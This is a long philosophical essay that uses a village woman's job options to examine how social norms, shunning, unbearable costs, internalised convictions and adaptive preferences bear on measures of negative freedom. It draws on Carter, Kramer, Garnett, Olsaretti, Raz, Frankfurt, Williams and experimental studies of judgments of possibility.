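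A sanction that falls on somebody else is another awkward case. Carter concedes that a threat to harm a third person whom the victim loves may succeed without removing any of the victim's options. He thinks this matters little in politics because legal systems rarely use such threats, which breed resentment and are hard to apply to everyone. But a village enforcing an informal norm can easily punish a family for what one daughter does. If Mina takes job C and nobody will marry her younger sister, the sister has plainly lost options. Carter also cites an argument by Kramer that even these threats affect what the victim herself can do. Perhaps Mina can no longer both take job C and dance at her sister's wedding, but losing that combination seems a poor measure of what holds her back.

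### Coercion without prevention

Garnett accepts the argument about combinations but thinks a person can be unfree even when nobody is preventing her from doing anything. In his Heart Chip case, A implants a chip in B's heart that will kill B if A presses a button, and uses it to make B serve A's every whim. After five years the chip breaks. Neither of them knows, and they carry on as before for another five years.

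In the first period, defying A would kill B, so an enormous number of combinations are closed to B. In the second, B could defy A and suffer nothing, so by a count of combinations B became free when the chip failed. But B still stoops to shine A's shoes in order not to die, and Garnett finds it perverse to call someone in this position perfectly free.

One might reply that B's ignorance is itself an obstacle. Kramer accepts that ignorance can make a person unfree, in proportion to how hard it is to overcome. A prisoner who doesn't know the code for a lock is unfree to open it, but less so if the code is hidden in his cell, where he might find it. Garnett answers that B's ignorance is easy to overcome, because B only has to disobey once and see what happens. He compares B with Kramer's example of Kathy, who never tries the door of the shed where she is held because she doesn't realize her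 kidnapper forgot to lock it. Kramer says she is free to leave and merely fails to use her freedom, and he would have to say the same of B.

The defender could also use the probabilities B believes rather than the real ones. This would give the intended result for Heart Chip, but it would make people less free whenever they became more suspicious. A woman who wrongly believed that her whole village was plotting against her would lose most of her options even though nobody had done anything.

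Carter gives a better answer by distinguishing the freedom to act from acting freely. He cites Joseph Goebbels's ironic remark that people could write whatever they wanted, provided the concentration camp did not frighten them. The remark wrongly suggests that frightened people lacked a freedom that brave people had. Both were free to write until the moment of arrest, but only the frightened stayed silent out of fear, and so chose silence less freely. Similarly, B acts unfreely throughout the ten years but is free to do many more things in the last five.

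Garnett draws the same distinction but thinks it does not settle the matter, because a theory of freedom should not describe a person as fully free when everything she does is coerced. He concludes that negative freedom consists of both not being prevented and not being subject to another person's will. But he also says that the broken chip does free B to do many things, and that this is important even if B never finds out. His objection is therefore to the view that freedom is only a matter of available options. It gives no reason to count those options differently, so someone who only wants to know whether job C is open to Mina can accept everything he says about Heart Chip.

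Both sides have more trouble with a case in which everyone in the village has stopped minding about jobs C and D, but Mina believes that they still do. All twelve combinations are open to her, and she takes job A out of fear. Carter treats bluffs and empty threats as minor exceptions, because people who never carry out their sanctions cannot keep control over many others for long. That seems right for governments, whose subjects regularly test them. But in a village where no woman ever takes job C, nobody finds out what would happen, and the mistaken belief can last. Garnett's second kind of freedom doesn't explain what is wrong either, because nobody is trying to impose their will on Mina, and the people she fears might even wish her luck.

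In another of Garnett's cases, Brain Chip, A secretly implants a chip in B so that, if B prefers to do x, A can make B prefer y. Carter, Kramer and most other theorists of negative freedom agree that hypnosis or brainwashing of this kind can make people less free. Garnett argues that they aren't entitled to this conclusion if freedom is only a matter of prevention. They hold that a person so virtuous that she would almost certainly never steal is still free to steal, because her own preferences can't prevent her from doing things. Suppose B was 99 per cent likely to do x and the chip makes B 99 per cent likely to do y. By the same reasoning, B's new preference doesn't prevent B from doing x, so B is still as free to do x as the virtuous person is to steal.

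Pointing out that B's preference came from somebody else doesn't help. A breeze too weak to stop you walking does not become an obstacle because someone made it with a fan. People also change each other's preferences by giving good reasons, without making anyone unfree. Garnett seems to me right that the count can't register Brain Chip. The same goes for a village that has taught its daughters from childhood to find job C disgusting, because they still have all twelve combinations if nobody would penalise them.

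A defender can accept this and add that the count was never meant to measure everything good about freedom. Boccacci argues this way about a slave whose kind master hardly ever interferes. The slave may have as many options as a free person, or more, but living under a master makes those options less valuable to have. One could likewise say that B's new freedom in Heart Chip is large but nearly worthless to B, who doesn't know it exists.

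### Obstacles that nobody designed

No one wrote the norm against jobs C and D, and perhaps no villager has ever intended to close any option to Mina. The economist Friedrich Hayek and some other libertarians hold that only deliberate obstacles limit freedom. On that view, it is doubtful that the norm limits Mina's freedom. Carter, Steiner and Kramer hold instead that an obstacle limits freedom if other people's conduct causes it, whether or not anyone intended it.

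This leaves the problem that in a large group no individual seems to cause the result. Suppose Mina can get her loan if at least three of her twelve neighbours contribute, and all twelve refuse. If any one of them had changed her mind, Mina still would not have got the loan. On Kramer's test, which Carter follows here, an action contributes to an obstacle if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together suffice for that obstacle. Any ten refusals are enough to deny Mina the loan, and within a given ten, every refusal is needed. Each of the twelve neighbours belongs to such a group, so each contributes to the obstacle, even if no one created the norm.

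Day's version of the view can also cover public opinion. In *Individual Liberty* (1983), Day treats even civil law as coercive, because courts can punish people who defy their orders. The title of his earlier essay, *Threats, Offers, Law, Opinion and Liberty* (1977), lists opinion alongside law. In *Being Unfree to and Being Unfree*, Panichas (1979) quotes that essay's central formula, that a person is unfree to do something if and only if someone else's action makes her "retrievably unable" to do it.

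The formula implies that disapproval limits Mina's liberty only when people act on it in a way that makes her unable to do something. A family that turns her out can take her back, so her inability is retrievable and she is unfree to live there. A permanent inability doesn't count, because Day thinks we can ask whether someone is free to do a thing only if she could do it. Oddly, this implies that relatives who maimed a woman for life would not make her unfree to do the things she could never do again.

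Panichas objects that a person can be unfree to do something without being any less free. His example is a doctor who temporarily cures a patient's congestion, so the patient can no longer clear his lungs by coughing. The doctor has made him retrievably unable to cough in this way, but no one would say he is less free. The concept of overall freedom offers an answer that Day's formula did not. The patient has lost one or two specific freedoms but has probably gained many more by being able to breathe.

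According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers, including David Miller and Kristján Kristjánsson, think an obstacle limits freedom only if somebody is morally responsible for it, not just causally responsible. This would distinguish neighbours who refuse Mina a loan to punish her from neighbours who refuse because their harvest failed, and that distinction seems worth making. But this view means people have to agree about moral responsibility before they can agree about her freedom. The villagers may say Mina brought the shunning on herself, while her friends blame the villagers. On the causal view, both sides can agree on what she cannot do and whose conduct prevents it, and then argue about blame.

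The two views may pick out the same obstacles if being responsible for an obstacle only means that others can ask you to answer for it, according to a recent argument by Huseynli (2026) reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A neighbour who avoids Mina could then be answerable for taking part in the shunning, even if the neighbour has done nothing that deserves blame.

She may well have done nothing wrong, because people are normally entitled to choose their friends. It is also unclear whether she has prevented anything. Theorists of negative freedom disagree about whether omissions can make someone unfree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person trapped at home by a snowdrift that a passer-by could easily clear. Steiner and Kramer hold that the passer-by does not make the trapped person unfree by leaving the snow there, while Miller and Kristjánsson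 hold that some such omissions do make people unfree.

Shunning consists largely of omissions, so a good part of Mina's count depends on whether failing to help someone can limit her freedom. A family that bars the door prevents her from entering, but a neighbour who doesn't lend her money only fails to help. If failures to help never limit freedom, shunning removes only the two combinations of a condemned job with a place in the house, leaving her with 11 of 12 when the chance of shunning is one half and 10 of 12 when it is certain. Carter gives a reason to include the loan as well. If someone has no money for an airline ticket, other people will physically stop her from boarding, so losing money leads to prevention later on, even if the person who caused the loss never touches her. This argument is harder to apply to friendship. Only a willing friend can provide a friend's company, and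 a woman whom nobody visits may be very lonely even though no one has prevented her from doing anything.

The neighbours have options too. Suppose the village council fined anyone who shunned a woman for her job. Mina would probably gain combinations, but every neighbour would lose the combination of shunning her and keeping their own money. If the neighbours simply stopped wanting to shun her, Mina's count would rise from 10 to 12 and theirs would stay the same, because on the negative view a person remains free to do things she no longer wants to do. So persuasion, unlike a fine, would reduce no one's freedom. Where persuasion fails, the council can use the count to list what each side would gain and lose from compulsion, but not to decide whether Mina's two combinations are worth more than the ones her neighbours would lose.

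## When an action costs too much to count as an option

A count of combinations treats job C as open to Mina even if she would certainly lose her home by taking it. Many people would find that odd and say she had no real choice. Their reasoning has three premises.

1. The cost of an action can be so high that it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to pay it.
2. If it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to pay the cost of an action, that action is not available.
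3. Some sanctions for breaking social norms cost that much.

It follows that some condemned actions are not options.

The first premise is hard to deny, and so is the third, at least for the worst sanctions. Bicchieri describes a Pakistani father in Milan who killed his daughter over the family's honour, and nobody could expect a young woman to accept death for breaking a rule. Most of the dispute is about the second premise. The philosophers who wrote most carefully about unbearable consequences do not clearly support it, because they were writing about whether people choose voluntarily.

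### Choosing because nothing else is acceptable

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen asked in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983) whether workers are forced to sell their labour. On his account, a person who is forced to do something may have alternatives, but none that is reasonable or acceptable. Cohen also held that people are free to do whatever they are forced to do, since nobody can be forced to do something that is closed to them. Lacking an acceptable alternative therefore puts pressure on a person's choice without changing what she is free to do.

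Serena Olsaretti, a political philosopher, gives a stricter definition, which Bornschein quotes. A choice is non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because the alternatives she believes she has are unacceptable. The person's beliefs determine which alternatives matter, but not whether they are acceptable. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) explains that Olsaretti distinguishes voluntariness from negative freedom and illustrates the difference with two invented cities. Daisy's city lies in a desert. She wants to leave but stays because she would die on the way. Nobody prevents her from leaving, so she is free to go, but she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy's city has an impenetrable fence around it, so she is unfree to leave. She stays because she likes living there, not because of the fence, so she stays voluntarily.

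Whether a choice is voluntary therefore depends on the person's reason for it. Two women in Mina's village might both take job A, one because she likes the work and the other because she dreads being shunned. They face the same jobs and the same neighbours, but only the second might be acting non-voluntarily. Even that is uncertain, because she does not take job A for lack of an acceptable alternative. Job B is perfectly acceptable too, and she acts non-voluntarily only in keeping to approved work. A norm could condemn 98 of 100 jobs and still leave the choice between the other two voluntary, so voluntariness is a poor guide to how many options a norm has removed.

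It does help with a case that gave theorists of negative freedom trouble, in which the villagers no longer mind about job C but Mina thinks they do. Colburn describes a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe because a robber is pointing a gun at her. The gun is empty, so she could have refused, but on Olsaretti's definition she acts non-voluntarily because she believes that refusing would kill her. Another manager, Grace, wrongly believes that the gun is empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. She acts voluntarily, though refusing would have got her shot. Mina is in Hilda's position if she believes that shunning is certain and would ruin her. All four jobs are open to her, but she keeps to two of them non-voluntarily. Telling her the truth would not add any jobs, but it would let her choose among the four voluntarily.

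### Raz's adequate range

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), assesses a person's whole range of options, because he wants to know whether she can be part author of her own life. He calls such a life autonomous. It requires suitable mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, sets out what makes a range adequate:

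- It includes choices with long-term consequences, such as careers and friends, as well as trivial ones.
- It is varied enough for the person to exercise, over her life, the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to use, such as moving around and imagining things.
- It does not leave her choices dominated by the need to protect the life she has.

Raz illustrates the first and last of these with two stories about people who cannot live autonomously. Polanowska-Sygulska (2025) retells both in *Wokół wybranych wątków filozofii moralnej Josepha Raza. Część II*. In one, a man is trapped in a pit for life with his basic needs met. He can still make choices, such as which side of his nose to scratch, but they are all short-term and trivial. In the other, a woman on a desert island is hunted by a beast, and staying alive takes all her strength and intelligence.

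Few social norms put anyone in the hunted woman's position, but Raz's last condition also covers less deadly threats. Someone who threatens to break a pianist's fingers leaves the pianist with an inadequate range of options, even if the pianist could live well without playing. Being shunned would likewise end Mina's life in the village, even if she might build a decent one in the city. But Raz counts a range as inadequate on this ground only if every option except one would make the person's present life unlikely to continue. Mina has two safe jobs, so her range meets this condition. It would not if the village also condemned job B and became more likely than not to shun her for taking it.

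In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall thinks we should ask which set of options would be best for a person, rather than which would be adequate. He argues, in part, that even excellent options do nothing for her autonomy if none of them engages her. On this view, a village that condemned the only two jobs Mina cared about would harm her more than one that condemned two jobs she found dull, although both would leave her two acceptable jobs.

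### From unbearable to unavailable

The second premise is appealing largely because "expect" can mean either "predict" or "demand". As a prediction that nobody will ever accept such consequences, it is false, since some women marry against their families' wishes knowing that their relatives may attack them. As a claim about what we may demand, it is true, since nobody may demand that these women take that risk. But that concerns how we should treat women who don't take the risk, and it doesn't follow that marrying wasn't an option for those who did.

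Leaving an action off the list of a person's options because it demands too much is more plausible when the list is used to decide what she can be held to. Suppose Mina applies for unemployment benefit and the office replies that she turned down job C. She could fairly answer that losing her home was too much to ask, so the office should not count job C among her options. Colburn likewise links non-voluntariness to excuses. For example, someone who took a dangerous job to avoid starving should not be denied healthcare because she took it. But a list made to decide what to excuse should not be used to decide what to help with. If a friend of Mina's had crossed job C off as unavailable, he would have no reason to look at the application form and see whether he could help her apply.

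### Whose standard sets the threshold?

Colburn sets the threshold at the point where the loss is more than someone could reasonably be expected to bear. He adds that we have to judge each option on its own merits, so one job does not become unacceptable just because another is so much better that refusing it would be foolish.

Olsaretti uses an objective standard to judge whether an option is acceptable, and suggests well-being as that standard. If each person set her own standard, she could make her choices non-voluntary, and escape responsibility for them, by being hard to please. Colburn imagines a party guest who considers champagne the only acceptable drink. On a subjective standard, he would drink it non-voluntarily. On an objective standard, a timid woman who cannot face a neighbour's frown has as many options as a bold one.

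An objective standard can still give different answers for different people. If two women were turned out of their family homes, one might have to sleep outdoors while the other had enough savings to rent a room, and that difference is objective, however either of them feels. People who crave approval are harder to classify. If coldness from her village would leave someone deeply depressed for a year, a standard based on well-being has to count that as a serious loss. Such a standard therefore disregards a champagne drinker's opinion of beer but includes a real vulnerability to contempt. An uncomfortable result is that she would gain options by becoming less sensitive, even if her neighbours stayed just as cruel. Somebody would also have to judge how badly their coldness would affect her, and she may be the only person who knows.

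Colburn includes the well-being of other people whose good the person treats as her own, which helps when a sanction falls on someone else. If Mina's job would stop her younger sister from marrying, a count of Mina's own combinations barely reflects the loss, but Colburn can treat it as a possibly unbearable cost to Mina.

Colburn leaves out moral reasons, however. In his example, Carlos will starve unless he takes a farm job that exposes him to dangerous pesticides, so he takes it non-voluntarily. But if Carlos could also grow coca for the drug trade in decent conditions, and refuses because he thinks it wrong, Colburn says he takes the farm job voluntarily, since otherwise we could not praise him for resisting. In a reply also titled *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti accepts Colburn's point about beliefs but argues that the moral character of options should affect whether a choice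 is voluntary. On Colburn's view, a woman who avoids job C because she thinks the work wrong still has that option, while on Olsaretti's, her alternatives might be unacceptable even if nobody would punish her.

### Shunning a cheat

Suppose a trader has swindled half the village, and nobody will lend him money or give him a room. He seems to deserve it, while Mina has harmed no one. If the threshold depends only on what a person would lose, the sanction removes the same options from both.

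In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that when other people's actions limit a person's alternatives, whether she then acts voluntarily depends on whether they had the right to act as they did. Mina's neighbours presumably have a right to keep their money, so by this rule she avoids job C as voluntarily as the trader goes without credit. Cohen objected that defining freedom in the same way would imply that a justly imprisoned murderer is not unfree. Olsaretti's *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) criticises Nozick's account of voluntary choice and argues that libertarian defences of the unrestrained market depend on moralised definitions like these.

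Olsaretti looks at the alternatives a person faces. A man with a gun at his head and a worker who must accept any wage or suffer severe hardship both lack an acceptable alternative. In Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, Anthony de Jasay complains that her scheme allows people to be forced without anyone forcing them. That may be a fair objection if the question is whom to blame, but it is weak if the question is which options a person has, since a flood can close a road without wronging the people who wanted to use it.

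Nozick's earlier essay *Coercion* (1969) raises a related difficulty. He distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with a baseline, the normal and expected course of events. A threat makes the consequences of an action worse than they would have been on that baseline. But if the village has always shunned women who take job C, shunning is normal, and a neighbour who announces it does not threaten Mina on this account. An old norm would then coerce her less than a new one. Nozick saw a similar problem in the case of a slave whose owner beats him every day and offers to skip a beating in return for a favour. He therefore let "expected" also mean what morality requires. To use this moralised baseline here, we would first have to settle whether the neighbours owe Mina any help.

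*Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, reports that Harry Frankfurt thought the normal course of events too unstable to serve as a baseline for telling threats from offers. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed comparing the proposal with what would happen without the proposer's contribution. Without her neighbours, Mina would have no loan anyway, so this baseline makes their refusal look like a poorer offer, as the merchant's higher price is. A cousin who promised to beat her would still be making a threat.

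Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) also uses a moralised baseline. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* explain, Wertheimer allowed several baselines and chose between them according to what was at issue. Burra describes how Wertheimer examined contracts, adoption, blackmail and plea bargaining and found no single theory that fitted them all. Informal pressure may be enough to release someone from a contract but not to excuse a crime. Such baselines help to decide who has a complaint against whom, but a count of options should leave that question out, as the causal view of obstacles does. It should record the trader's loss and Mina's as equal, and treat whether to do anything about the trader's loss as a separate question.

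Colburn's threshold is the loss we could "reasonably" expect someone to bear. Judgments about justice can easily affect this threshold, because most people would reasonably expect a swindler to bear more than Mina. Only a threshold defined by well-being alone treats the two alike.

### A cut-off or a discount

Mina's sanction cost for job C is 50 units, because she has an even chance of losing 100. If 50 is unbearable, she has two jobs to choose from. With enough savings to rent a room and do without most of the loan, she would lose only 40 if shunned. Her sanction cost would then be 20, and she would have four jobs to choose from. The norm is the same in both cases, and it seems right that it restricts her more when she is poor.

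The threshold has to depend on the probability of a loss as well as its size. If any chance of an unbearable loss made an action unavailable, nobody would have the option of crossing a busy road. But with a threshold that depends on probability, tiny changes can have huge effects. The table compares a cut-off at an expected cost of 50 with a simple discount, in which a condemned job counts as 1 minus one-hundredth of its expected cost. In this comparison, Mina has no savings.

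| Chance of shunning | Jobs, with a cut-off | Jobs, with a discount |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 51% | 2 | 2.98 |
| 49% | 4 | 3.02 |
| 10% | 4 | 3.80 |
| 0% | 4 | 4.00 |

With the cut-off, a fall in the risk from 51 to 49 per cent doubles the number of jobs she has, but a fall from certainty to 51 per cent, which would matter far more to her, doesn't change the number. An assistant that tried to raise this number would ignore women in the greatest danger and look for those whose risk is just above the cut-off.

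Sanctions that build up slowly can also stay below a cut-off. Colburn says that a heavy drinker who quits to avoid an early death does so voluntarily, since one more drink is unlikely to kill him. If Mina's neighbours grew a little colder with each week she spent in job C, no single week would harm her much, and we would never judge the job unacceptable if we assessed it week by week. We would have to assess the job as a whole.

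Theories of power offer a model for the discount. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1962 that a measure of one person's power over another should include both what it costs the first person to use the power and what it would cost the second to refuse. He called the second cost the strength of the power. The strength of the village's power over Mina is therefore her sanction cost, 50 units, while shunning her may cost the neighbours almost nothing. In *Toward a Theory of Social Power* (1972), the philosopher Alvin Goldman started from whether a person would get an outcome if she wanted it, and gave her less power over it the more it would cost her to get. So Mina has some power to hold job C, but less than a woman whose neighbours don't care.

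These accounts don't need to specify the point where a cost becomes unbearable, but someone still has to choose how fast the discount grows. The rule in the table also contains a hidden threshold, because a job counts for nothing once its expected cost reaches 100. Anyone who also deducts the combinations that shunning would rule out has to avoid counting the same loss to Mina twice.

Adding up discounted options can also hide whether a person has any safe option, a problem that Raz's example of the hunted woman makes obvious. Suppose another village condemns all ten jobs a woman could take, and each has an expected cost of 80. Each job counts as 0.2, so her total is two, the same as that of a woman with two approved jobs and no others. But only the second woman can work without a grave risk of losing her home. A measure of options must therefore also include the cost of the person's safest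 option, to distinguish between these two women.

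## Norms a person has made her own

Deducting a sanction from the value of job C makes sense when other people impose the sanction. Suppose instead that people in Mina's village would no longer shun a woman for taking job C or job D. Four women avoid both jobs anyway.

- Mina has not heard that the village relented, and still fears that it would shun her.
- Tara knows that nobody would mind and sees nothing wrong with the work, but she grew up hearing that it was disgraceful and would feel guilty for years.
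- Leela cannot bring herself to apply. She doesn't compare job C with job A and find it worse, because for her it is out of the question.
- Asha has thought about the norm, listened to people who reject it, and decided that it is right.

If we count combinations, each woman has all twelve, because nobody would penalise her. Measures based on burdens or motives can distinguish between the women.

| | Combinations | Jobs, after deducting costs | Does she avoid job C voluntarily? |
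|---|---|---|---|
| Mina (fear) | 12 | 4, because the real cost is zero | no, if she thinks shunning would ruin her |
| Tara (guilt) | 12 | fewer than 4, or only 2 with a cut-off if the guilt is unbearable | no, if the guilt would be unbearable |
| Leela (unthinkable) | 12 | unclear, because she is not weighing costs | unclear |
| Asha (agreement) | 12 | 4, unless her guilt counts as a cost | yes for Colburn, perhaps not for Olsaretti |

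Asha would presumably feel at least as guilty as Tara if she took job C. Anyone who uses a measure that deducts guilt must therefore either say that Asha has fewer jobs open to her because of her conviction or explain why her guilt should not be deducted.

*Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005) offers a possible explanation. It argues that people identify with some of their attitudes and disown others, and that someone moved by a desire she disowns acts against her will. On this view, Tara is less free than Asha because she disowns the shame that moves her, whereas Asha accepts her conviction as her own. But Frankfurt also thinks that people can accept an attitude in weary resignation, and that its origin doesn't matter. If Tara resigned herself to her shame, she would apparently become as free as Asha, which seems too easy a way to gain freedom.

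### What a person cannot bring herself to do

Frankfurt called a condition like Leela's volitional necessity. One of his examples is Martin Luther, who declared that he could do no other. *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift*, a commentary on addiction, points out that Luther knew he was in one sense able to do what he said he could not. He did not do it because he cared too much about something else.

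Bernard Williams, in *Moral Incapacity* (1993), distinguished moral incapacity from ordinary psychological incapacity. Roman Altshuler explains the difference in *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, edited by Perry and Herrera (2013). Someone with a psychological incapacity would fail if she tried. Altshuler, for example, can't write a paper a month before its deadline, and he takes this as given when he plans his work. Someone with a moral incapacity will not try. She may deliberate, conclude that she cannot do the thing, and so discover something about herself. But she need not have deliberated, as long as her character would have led her to that conclusion.

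This suggests a test for Leela. If she would freeze over the application form however hard she tried, job C is closed to her in much the same way as a job that needs a skill she lacks. If she would fill it in easily once she started, she has the option and won't use it. But telling someone that she would succeed if she tried is little comfort when she cannot try, and Williams held that nobody can drop a moral incapacity at will. *Moral incapacity and deliberation* (1999) lists three difficulties for Williams's idea, including doubt about whether people like Leela are really incapable.

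*Responsibility Regarding the Unthinkable* (Zimmerman 1995) gives a reason to count unthinkable actions among a person's options. Connie sees a child in the street, bleeding heavily from the head, while other pedestrians walk past. She rushes to help, and could not have seriously considered ignoring him. If unthinkable actions are not options, Connie has fewer options than the people who walked past, and she would gain one by becoming callous. Yet an agoraphobe who cannot step outside his house does seem to lack an option. Frankfurt and others would point out that Connie welcomes her incapacity and the agoraphobe does not. Zimmerman finds it hard to see how welcoming an irresistible impulse could make anyone free.

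He also notes that a person who cannot do something now may still have the power to do it later, just as someone who speaks no Swahili can arrange to take lessons. Leela could visit the workplace, talk to women who do the job elsewhere, and apply in the spring. Job C may therefore be one of her options this year, even if it is not one today.

Deducting a cost does not work for an unthinkable action. According to *Unthinkable actions*, an action is unthinkable for someone if and only if she judges that she should never treat anything as a reason for doing it. This may describe some of the labourers in Odisha who refused every bonus, in which case any price an observer wrote down for them would be invented.

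### Why condemned actions can seem impossible

People often say that somebody "can't" do a thing when they know that nothing would stop her. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, report three studies of how people judge possibility. Participants read short stories about people with a problem. In one that Phillips (2017) describes, Josh's car breaks down on the way to the airport, and participants judge whether it is possible for him to do each of several things:

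- hail a taxi, which is ordinary;
- fix the car by banging on it, which is improbable;
- sneak onto public transport, which is immoral;
- sell his car for a ride, which is irrational;
- teleport, which is physically impossible.

The researchers used 144 such actions. Half of the participants had to answer within a second and a half, and the other half had time to reflect. *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (Phillips, 2017) reports that hurried participants called immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40 per cent of the time, while those who reflected rarely did. The Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) puts the figure for immoral actions at a quarter on reflection and as many as half under time pressure. Hurry makes a large difference in both accounts, but a quarter is more often than "rarely" suggests.

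The pattern was similar when the researchers asked what a person "could", "might" or "may" do. They also asked whether people in stories had been forced to act as they did. Phillips reports that these judgments depended on the quick sense of what is possible, not the considered one.

Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the effect in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, which means that reviewers approved the study's plan before the researchers saw any results. The effect varied with how immoral the action was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. They also expected the effect to change when the stories were set in a war, where the rules about killing differ, but the war setting did not change it as they predicted. This is a reason for caution about villages, because it is not clear that people's quick sense of what is possible follows the local rules.

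A later study from Phillips's laboratory, *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, found the effect again with 192 people and 240 actions. It also addresses the objection that hurried people may just answer "no" more often or answer at random. Under time pressure, participants called physically impossible actions possible more often, which a bias toward "no" cannot explain. Random answers would have weakened the correlations between different kinds of judgment, but time pressure strengthened them.

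The same paper describes earlier work in which children aged three to five judged stealing about as impossible as breaking a physical law. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* reports that children gave similar answers whether researchers asked what could happen or what had ever happened. This suggests that a child who says someone can't steal may mean more than that he mustn't, because a question about what has happened is harder to interpret as one about what is allowed.

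Fiery Cushman told the Harvard Gazette that people call immoral actions impossible in order to concentrate on things worth considering. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) conclude in *How we know what not to think* that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. If no woman in a village has ever taken job C and everyone thinks badly of it, the job is unlikely to come to a woman's mind. A woman who has never thought of it still has all twelve combinations. On Kramer's view of ignorance, she might be unfree, but only slightly, because one conversation could be enough to overcome her ignorance.

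These experiments help explain why villagers might say that Mina can't take job C, but they don't show that a measure of options should exclude that job. People mostly withdraw the judgment when they have time to think, so everyday opinion supports both answers. Even in a hurry, participants judged most immoral actions possible. They were also judging what strangers in stories could do, such as hijack a car or lie about nuts in a cake, rather than whether they themselves could take a decent job that their neighbours dislike.

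The experiments weaken one argument for leaving job C out, that most people would say Mina had no choice. If people judge whether someone was forced by relying on a quick sense of what is possible, and that sense already excludes much of what they think is wrong, their answer may partly reflect what they think of job C. A villager who approves of the norm might say Mina had no choice more readily than a visitor who doesn't.

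### Adapting to a norm, or bargaining with it

Asha's agreement with the norm may itself be a product of the norm. An adaptive preference is one a person forms by adjusting to restricted options. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In Elster's account, the adjustment happens without the person noticing, and it spares her the frustration of wanting what she can't have. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

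The economist Amartya Sen used a similar idea to criticise measuring welfare by satisfaction. People who have been deprived for a long time learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure of their contentment hides how little they have. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln for less than the men earned and did not protest, because she thought that was how things were. Nussbaum proposes judging such lives by a list of central capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be, whether or not they choose to. A person who is fasting has the ability to eat that a starving person lacks, even if both say they don't want food.

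In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader objects to treating women like Jayamma as if oppression had damaged their ability to choose. A woman who appears to submit to a norm is often making a sensible choice when her options are bad. She may comply because it gets her a marriage, a house or the protection of her relatives, and stop once she can get those things in another way. Khader still thinks outside help is called for when a preference conflicts with a person's basic flourishing and she would probably give it up in better conditions, but outsiders have to work out with her whether that is the case.

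Suppose the village still shuns women, and Mina tells a visiting researcher that women belong in jobs like A. She loses nothing by saying so, and it pleases the aunts who own the house. The researcher might conclude that she agrees with the norm, as Asha does, although she would apply for job C as soon as the shunning stopped. If he then deducted nothing for the norm because he thought she accepted it, he would leave out the sanctions that made her seem to accept it.

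Many of the refusers in Odisha, though, seem to have been acting on conviction rather than bargaining. A planning model based only on people's behavior cannot distinguish these motives any better than the researcher can.

### The nun and the indoctrinated village

Suppose a measure of freedom makes a deduction for a norm only when the person rejects it. While the village still shuns women with probability one half, jobs C and D might each count as half a job for Mina, giving her three jobs in total. If the village then thoroughly indoctrinated her into agreeing with the norm, her total would rise to four. The measure would therefore count indoctrination as increasing her freedom by as much as ending the shunning would.

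A measure could instead deduct for every norm that keeps someone from doing something, even if she agrees with it. It would then count a contented nun as confined because she would never marry, an observant Jew because he would never eat pork, and Connie because of her compassion.

Counting combinations regardless of what anyone prefers avoids both results. How free the nun is depends on what other people would do if she left the convent and married. If nobody would stop her or punish her, she has those combinations, and her contentment doesn't change the count. Indoctrinating Mina would not raise her count either. It might lower other women's counts, because villagers who sincerely believe in a norm are probably more willing to punish those who break it. The drawback, as with Garnett's Brain Chip, is that an observer cannot tell from the count whether a village has trained its daughters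 so well that it no longer needs to punish anyone.

An observer could identify the problem in that village by looking at how preferences arose and disregarding any agreement that grew out of fear or a lack of alternatives. However, he would need a biography of everyone he measured, and he would find few people whose convictions passed. Believers and atheists alike mostly took their first opinions from whoever raised them, and a preference that began as sour grapes can survive years of honest reflection. Frankfurt would ignore the history, because he thinks only how a person now defines and manages herself matters. Anyone who finds that too permissive has to separate indoctrination from ordinary upbringing, which is hard to do without first deciding which norms are bad.

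Whether someone could leave is easier to find out. Elster argued that if a person is free to do something and also free not to do it, her wish to do it cannot be an adjustment to necessity, although something else may have distorted it. If a nun could leave tomorrow and have somewhere to live, her wish to stay is not such an adjustment, but a believer's might be if his parents would mourn him as dead when he left. He cannot combine leaving with keeping his parents, so asking about exit mostly means counting combinations for one especially important choice.

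Being allowed to leave also does little for Leela, who cannot bring herself to do it, or for a woman who has never heard of anyone leaving. It would help more to know whether they have met people who live differently, and whether they could try job C for a month and come back. These facts show what a person has had the chance to consider, and adding them to a count of what others would let her do would obscure both. Keeping them separate distinguishes a nun who knows what she gave up from a girl whose village taught her never to think about alternatives, even if both have every combination open to them.

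## Norms as domination, and norms that create options

In *Introductory*, the first chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill sets out to find the limits of society's legitimate power over the individual. He thought public opinion could be a worse tyranny than many kinds of political oppression. Its penalties are usually milder than the law's, but it leaves people fewer means of escape and reaches further into the details of their lives, until it enslaves "the soul itself". In the second chapter, writing about people with unpopular views on religion, he added that opinion can be as effective as law against anyone who is not rich enough to do without other people's goodwill. He thought stopping such a person from earning a living was as bad as imprisoning him.

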